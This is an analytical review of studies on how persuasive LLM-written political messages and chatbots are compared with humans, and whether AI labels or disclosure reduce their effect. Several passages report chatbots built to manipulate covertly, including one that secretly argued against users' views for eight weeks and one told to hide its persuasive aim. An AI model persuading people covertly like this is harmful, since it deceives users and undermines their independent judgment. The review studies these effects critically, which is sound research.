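The team also analysed the 200 messages, 100 from the models and 100 from lay writers, with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and negations. The results mostly match the readers' impressions. LLM messages averaged 83 on the program's measure of analytic language, compared with 59 for human messages. Lay writers used "I" and similar words about once per message, and the models almost never did. The models used "we" and similar words about six times per message, twice as often as the lay writers. Human messages contained about four negations each, and LLM messages about two.

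Readers thought the human authors were angrier, but the program found no significant difference in emotional tone. Its tone score weighs positive words against negative ones, so it can miss a difference in anger. The lay writers' negations and more frequent use of "they" may have contributed to the impression, since a complaint about what "they" refuse to do can sound angry without any angry words.

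The program's scores and the readers' ratings differed most on authenticity. The program scored LLM messages far lower than human messages (7 against 30), yet readers' ratings of the author's authenticity did not differ significantly between the two. The program's score is based only on word counts, and words like "I" tend to raise it. A reader who believes a person wrote the text can find even an impersonal essay sincere.

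LLM messages also required a slightly higher reading level (grade 12.3 against 11.1), but this evidence is weaker than the rest because the p-value of 0.028 appears to be uncorrected. Readers do not necessarily find such text harder to read. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* found that readers rated GPT-4o's messages as easier to read, more truthful and more likeable than lay writers' messages, even though the lay writers' messages were objectively easier. The ratings followed the same pattern when the researchers matched the messages on reading ease, and again when they also matched the arguments.

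### Whether the impressions did the persuading

Bai and colleagues then asked whether these impressions help explain why the messages worked. They used mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. For logic, the calculation has two steps. A regression estimates how much more logical the LLM's author seemed, which was 3.47 points. Another regression estimates how much more support goes with each extra point of logic, among people who read the same kind of message. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

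indirect effect = difference in the rating × extra support per rating point

The reported indirect effect for logic is 0.38, where a positive value favours the LLM messages. If the mediation analysis used the same rating difference of 3.47 points, each extra point of logic was associated with about 0.11 points of support (3.47 × 0.11 = 0.38).

| Perception of the author | Indirect effect, LLM minus human | 95% confidence interval |
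|---|---|---|
| Used facts and evidence | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.74 |
| Logical | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| Less angry | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.47 |
| Unique | -0.60 | -1.01 to -0.24 |
| Original | -0.72 | -1.21 to -0.35 |

"Original" is not one of the twelve traits, and the main text does not explain where it came from. The text also gives no indirect effect for story-telling, the trait on which the two kinds of author differed most.

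The five indirect effects add up to -0.26, almost the same as the overall difference of about -0.29 points between LLM and human messages. This match is probably a coincidence, not evidence that the five perceptions explain the whole difference. Adding indirect effects makes sense only when one model estimates them together, so that each includes only what the others leave out, and the main text does not describe such a model. Readers who find an author original will usually also find that author unique, so adding estimates from separate models would count that shared impression twice. Facts and logic overlap in much the same way.

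The second step of the calculation has a deeper problem. The researchers assigned messages at random, so the difference in logic ratings is a real effect of the messages. But they did not randomly assign how logical each reader found the author. Suppose a mother reads an essay for a smoking ban and changes her mind because it reminds her of her son's asthma. She then rates the author as highly logical, because people tend to think well of arguments that have just persuaded them. If many readers do this, support and logic ratings will rise together. The LLM messages did get higher logic ratings, so the product of the two steps will be positive even if logic persuaded nobody.

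*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* ran into the same difficulty. Participants agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI, but the researchers warn that this correlation does not show what caused what. There is also some direct evidence that impressions can change without much change in influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, explicit warnings that an AI tended to flatter its users made it seem less objective and less trustworthy but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. But those shifts in perception were small, so one would expect any resulting change in influence to be small too.

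Bai and colleagues write that the results "should be interpreted with caution" because mediation analysis has limited ability to identify causes, and they call the evidence for different mechanisms suggestive. Stanford University was less careful in its account, reporting that participants suggested human appeals drew their power from narrative and personal experience, when the analysis rests on how participants rated the authors. A stronger test would vary the trait itself, for example by having the same model argue for the same policy once with a personal story and once with statistics.

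### Telling readers the source

Nearly all the Stanford readers assumed a human had written the messages. A labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that an AI label would not have made the messages less persuasive. They used one GPT-4o message for each of four policies: research on engineering the climate, importing drugs, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for content. They corrected factual errors by hand and, in the AI label, attributed the messages to "an expert AI model".

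Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points more, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The interval rules out the label reducing the effect by more than about a fifth. The comparison with no label is the more relevant one for a disclosure law, because human texts would usually carry no label. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

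Some results leave room for doubt. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, messages with the AI label were 1.82 points less persuasive than those with the human label (-3.74 to 0.10). But the exclusion removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. If sceptical readers are harder to persuade, dropping more of them from the human-label group would make the human label look more effective than it was. Age was the only one of five background characteristics that mattered, with older participants responding worse to the AI label than to the human one.

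Gallegos and colleagues offer a reason why the label had so little effect. Their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can find credible whoever wrote the message. A moving personal story might lose more of its persuasive effect if readers learned that a machine had made it up. If so, labels may do little to weaken messages in the style that readers noticed in the Stanford study, with more logic and fewer stories.

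Labelling a message as AI-written might even make people more receptive to it when they disagree with it. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with about 2,100 people, who each read an argument against their own view. Within each experiment, everyone read the same text and only the stated source differed. In one experiment, on universal healthcare, participants rated ChatGPT as more informative than a human expert (6.35 against 5.82), less biased (4.21 against 5.06) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54). In another, on vaccination, they were more receptive to an argument credited to Google's Bard than to one credited to a social media influencer. In a third, on gun control, people felt warmer towards the other side after reading an argument credited to an AI model than after reading one credited to an advocacy group (40.5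 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer).

These results fit with the null result of Gallegos and colleagues better than they first appear to. Lu and colleagues chose divisive issues and readers who disagreed. They mostly measured openness to the other side and found only preliminary evidence of changed opinions. Many people also distrust influencers and advocacy groups as sources. Since no group read the text without a source, the experiments can't show what would happen if a law added an AI label to an unlabelled message.

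However, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Labels also seem to matter more for pictures. In both experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they lowered belief in what an AI-generated image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This difference makes sense, because readers can still judge a labeled argument on its merits, but a fake photograph is not evidence of what it shows.

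### Disclosure as a remedy

Bai and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider mandatory disclosure of LLM-generated political content, along with watermarks, detection software and limits built into the models. Disclosure would tell people that an LLM wrote a message, which the Stanford readers did not know. But the results of Gallegos and colleagues suggest that an AI label alone would do little to make the messages less persuasive. The findings of Lu and colleagues raise the possibility that a label would backfire among readers who oppose the policy a message supports.

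Telling people what an AI is trying to do may reduce its influence more than labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including which position it would argue for and that it should hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. Lu and colleagues had found that people credit AI with less intent to persuade, and this disclosure contradicts that belief. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned almost nothing new from the AI label. Readers who take an essay for human work would learn more from one.

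Disclosure may also discourage campaigns from using AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports surveys of 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, who judged campaign outreach less acceptable when they expected a chatbot instead of a human campaigner. They were judging a description, whereas people in the chatbot experiment had the conversation themselves. Those people judged the campaign more harshly only when its intent was disclosed, and not when they saw the AI label alone.

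Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters such as politics, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule exempts text that has been through human review or editorial control if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A campaign could therefore have a knowledgeable employee check the substance of each LLM message, then publish it without a label. Picking the most persuasive of five messages, as people did for the Human-in-the-Loop condition, would probably not count as review.

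The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports that 31 US states had laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, and that 28 of them required disclosure. Such laws target fabricated images, video and audio more than written arguments, and campaigns do not always follow them. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes a video by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that showed AI-generated versions of two Democratic politicians. The video did not mention AI, although New York law requires political communications to disclose its use, and the state's Democratic Party filed a complaint.

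## Whether the result holds for expert writers, newer models and everyday life

The Stanford team compared early models with amateur writers and measured opinions right after people read a message. Since then, researchers have tested stronger writers and stronger models, mostly in conversation, and have begun to study persuasion outside surveys.

### Professional persuaders

The lay writers in the Stanford experiments were an easy benchmark. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' and did better on some issues. Telling the model to write as a Democrat or a Republican did not make its messages significantly more persuasive. But GPT-4 was a stronger model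 than the two in the Stanford experiments, so this result doesn't show that an LLM from 2022 could have matched an expert.

It probably couldn't have, judging by how much skill matters in conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and then rated the policy again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI shifted them.

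| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who did best in a tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and a tool for studying the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

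The debaters moved people about 1.8 times as far as the random laypeople did. If experts had the same advantage in writing, they would have moved the Stanford readers by nearly 5 points, compared with about 2.7 for the lay writers and 2.4 for the LLMs. This is a rough guess, since arguing live takes skills that writing an essay doesn't. Still, it suggests that in 2022 the LLMs roughly matched lay writers but not experts.

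The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, did no better than the amateurs who had done well in the tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

### Larger and newer models

Bai and colleagues expected the persuasive effects they found to persist with GPT-4 because its messages used language similar to that of the earlier models. They did not test whether the GPT-4 messages changed anyone's mind. Similar language is weak evidence that messages are equally persuasive, because two essays can have the same tone and reading level while one has much better arguments.

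Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the missing test for models up to early 2024, showing messages from 24 models to 25,982 people. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but with sharply diminishing returns, so the best models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on the subject, and a model that already does both every time can't improve further in that way. On this evidence, the Stanford team's expectation was reasonable, and a single message from GPT-4 should have worked at least about as well as one from GPT-3.5.

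The study is out of date as a guide to the strongest models. Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced models it tested were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Developers also change models in ways other than making them larger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Rand, Summerfield and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 people. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Both had a larger effect than increasing the size of the model. The Stanford researchers had only asked the models to try their best, so the models may have been less persuasive than they would have been in a campaign with a carefully tested prompt.

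A prompt that helps one model may not help another. In their first experiment, which had 12,988 participants, Chen and colleagues told some chatbots only to persuade and others to persuade with information. The information prompt had worked best in the earlier research. Here it made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

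The models also differed somewhat in how much they persuaded people. When they argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the cheaper in-state rate for college, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of supporters by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, where the chatbots argued against an increase, Claude again had the largest effect, at 15.9 points, and GPT-4.1 had the smallest, at 11.7. The differences among the models were smaller than the difference between the chatbots and the video. But a seven-turn conversation takes far more of a person's attention than a short video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also beat a human who had as much time.

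These percentages can't be compared directly with the Stanford results. They count people who switched to supporting a policy, which someone can do by moving only 10 points, from 45 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The closest comparison is with GPT-4o's single messages in the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. Those messages had three or four times the effect of the Stanford ones, though some of the difference surely arose because the policies were less contested.

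### A conversation instead of a single text

Hölbling and colleagues, whose meta-analysis found almost no average difference between LLMs and humans, also tested whether conversation gives LLMs an advantage. When they looked at format alone, LLMs did 0.05 standard deviations worse with single messages than in conversation, a gap that was not significant. When they also accounted for the model and the topic, the gap grew to 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.77).

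The larger figure is based on very little evidence. All five estimates for GPT-3 models come from single messages and all three for Claude come from conversations, so GPT-4 is the only model family that appears in both formats. One study tested it in conversations about politics, and another tested it with single messages about health. The calculation can therefore separate the effect of format from the effect of topic only by applying the difference between politics and health found in the GPT-3 studies. It also implies that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models, other things being equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that a statistical model with so many factors and so few studies may overfit, meaning that it may describe chance patterns in the data.

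They also wrongly list the Stanford messages from Study 2 as shorter than 200 words, although both the LLM and the human messages averaged more than that. This doesn't change the results, because length was not a factor in their calculation.

The 2026 experiments are much better evidence, and they seem at first to contradict the Stanford ones. LLMs and laypeople were about equally persuasive in 2022, but in 2026 AI models moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople.

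Much of the explanation is how much each side could write. The LLM messages in the Stanford studies were only about a fifth longer than the human ones. In conversation, with no limits on length or speed, the AI averaged 6.5 replies of 294 words each, or about 1,900 words in all, seven to ten times the length of a Stanford message. The coached debaters wrote about 280 words in total. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's length and speed, its text fell to about 350 words and its lead over these debaters disappeared.

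Length can't fully explain the difference, because even under those limits the AI moved people by nearly 10 points, about twice as far as the random laypeople had in the earlier experiment. The text-davinci models had no such lead over amateurs. Part of the gap may come from effort, since the random laypeople had no time to prepare and could win only £10. But the most likely explanation is that newer models also write more persuasively, word for word, than the Stanford ones did. If so, a single essay by a current model would probably persuade people more than one by the lay writers of 2022, and the parity in the Stanford results applies to only one generation of models.

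The content of the extra words seems to matter more than their number. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is only a correlation, and the groups differed in many other ways. But when the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into the same model, the number of claims was the better predictor.

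*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, suggests the same. Instructing the AI to be as brief as possible roughly halved its text without detectably weakening its effect. A version without facts lowered belief by only 3.8 points, while one that offered facts but had no instruction to persuade lowered it by 11.6. Believers in a conspiracy theory may respond to facts more than people with a view on taxes do, since their belief is itself a claim about facts. The finding is still consistent with the tie between the AI and the debaters, because cutting replies to about a fifth of their length leaves much less room for evidence than cutting them by half.

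### From a survey to ordinary use

Survey participants are paid to read a political message to the end, which few people do in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives the best indication so far of how much this matters. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

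The eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Comparing the Stanford messages with these results requires an assumption about how much readers' opinions varied. If the standard deviation was 25 points, an effect of 3 points would be 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open conversation's effect and more than three times the secret campaign's.

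Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. The argument is strong for chatbots that people use for their own purposes. Someone who wants a recipe gives the chatbot no opening to discuss taxes, so the effect of 0.034 reflects both how seldom people raise a policy and how well the chatbot argues when they do. The argument is weaker for campaigns that send people unsolicited messages, such as essays like those in the Stanford study, though recipients can delete them.

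An effect of one percentage point could also matter if it were real and enough people used the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, and that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could try to sway users this way without their agreeing to a debate. But with roughly a thousand people per group, the margin of error is large relative to an estimate of 0.034, and the true effect could be close to zero.

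The effects also fade over time. The Stanford team did not follow up with its readers, but Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. If the Stanford messages faded at the same rate as the AI conversations, about 0.4 of their 3 points would have been left by then. Still, some of the AI's effect lasted, which suggests that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

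People can also change their opinions without changing their behaviour, for example by moving a slider from 40 to 46 and still voting as before. Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. So AI persuasion can move people to act, at least when they are giving away money they have just received. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

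### Cheap persuasion and the 2026 midterms

Bai and colleagues worried more about the low price of LLM-written messages than about the strength of any single one. An LLM can produce thousands of texts at almost no cost, whereas a campaign that relies on people must find and pay a writer for each one. In Stanford University's 2025 account of the research, Willer said that effects this small would not by themselves "destabilize society", but he was concerned about how campaigns would use the technology in the 2026 midterm elections.

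AI can write a campaign's messages cheaply, but they can persuade only the people who read them. Suppose a campaign sends an essay to a million voters and one in twenty reads it. If the essay raises support by 3 points among readers, average support among the million rises by 0.15 points, and most of that fades within months. Writing a thousand versions helps only if more people read them or the versions suit their readers better. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that, for online content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how much it persuades each of them.

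Opposing campaigns can use the same tools, so some of the effects should cancel out. They may not cancel fully, since a side with more money can reach more people. Readers also can't be relied on to reject false arguments. In the conversation experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

By the autumn of 2026, campaigns had moved from essays to conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published on 30 October, describes a growing number of midterm campaigns using chatbots to text with voters. The chatbots draw on campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and had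 drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. His campaign still adopted the chatbots, as another way to make voters feel heard.

It is unknown whether such texting changed any votes. Before the election, Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that persuades better than the best humans, its effects should already be visible. He found no evidence of them.

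That argument counts against the idea that AI is irresistibly persuasive, since such an effect would presumably have left some trace. It is much weaker against effects as small as those the Stanford team measured, because so many other things move an election that nobody could find a shift of a fraction of a point in the results. A campaign could test for one by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves afterwards, but it would need a very large list to detect so small a difference.
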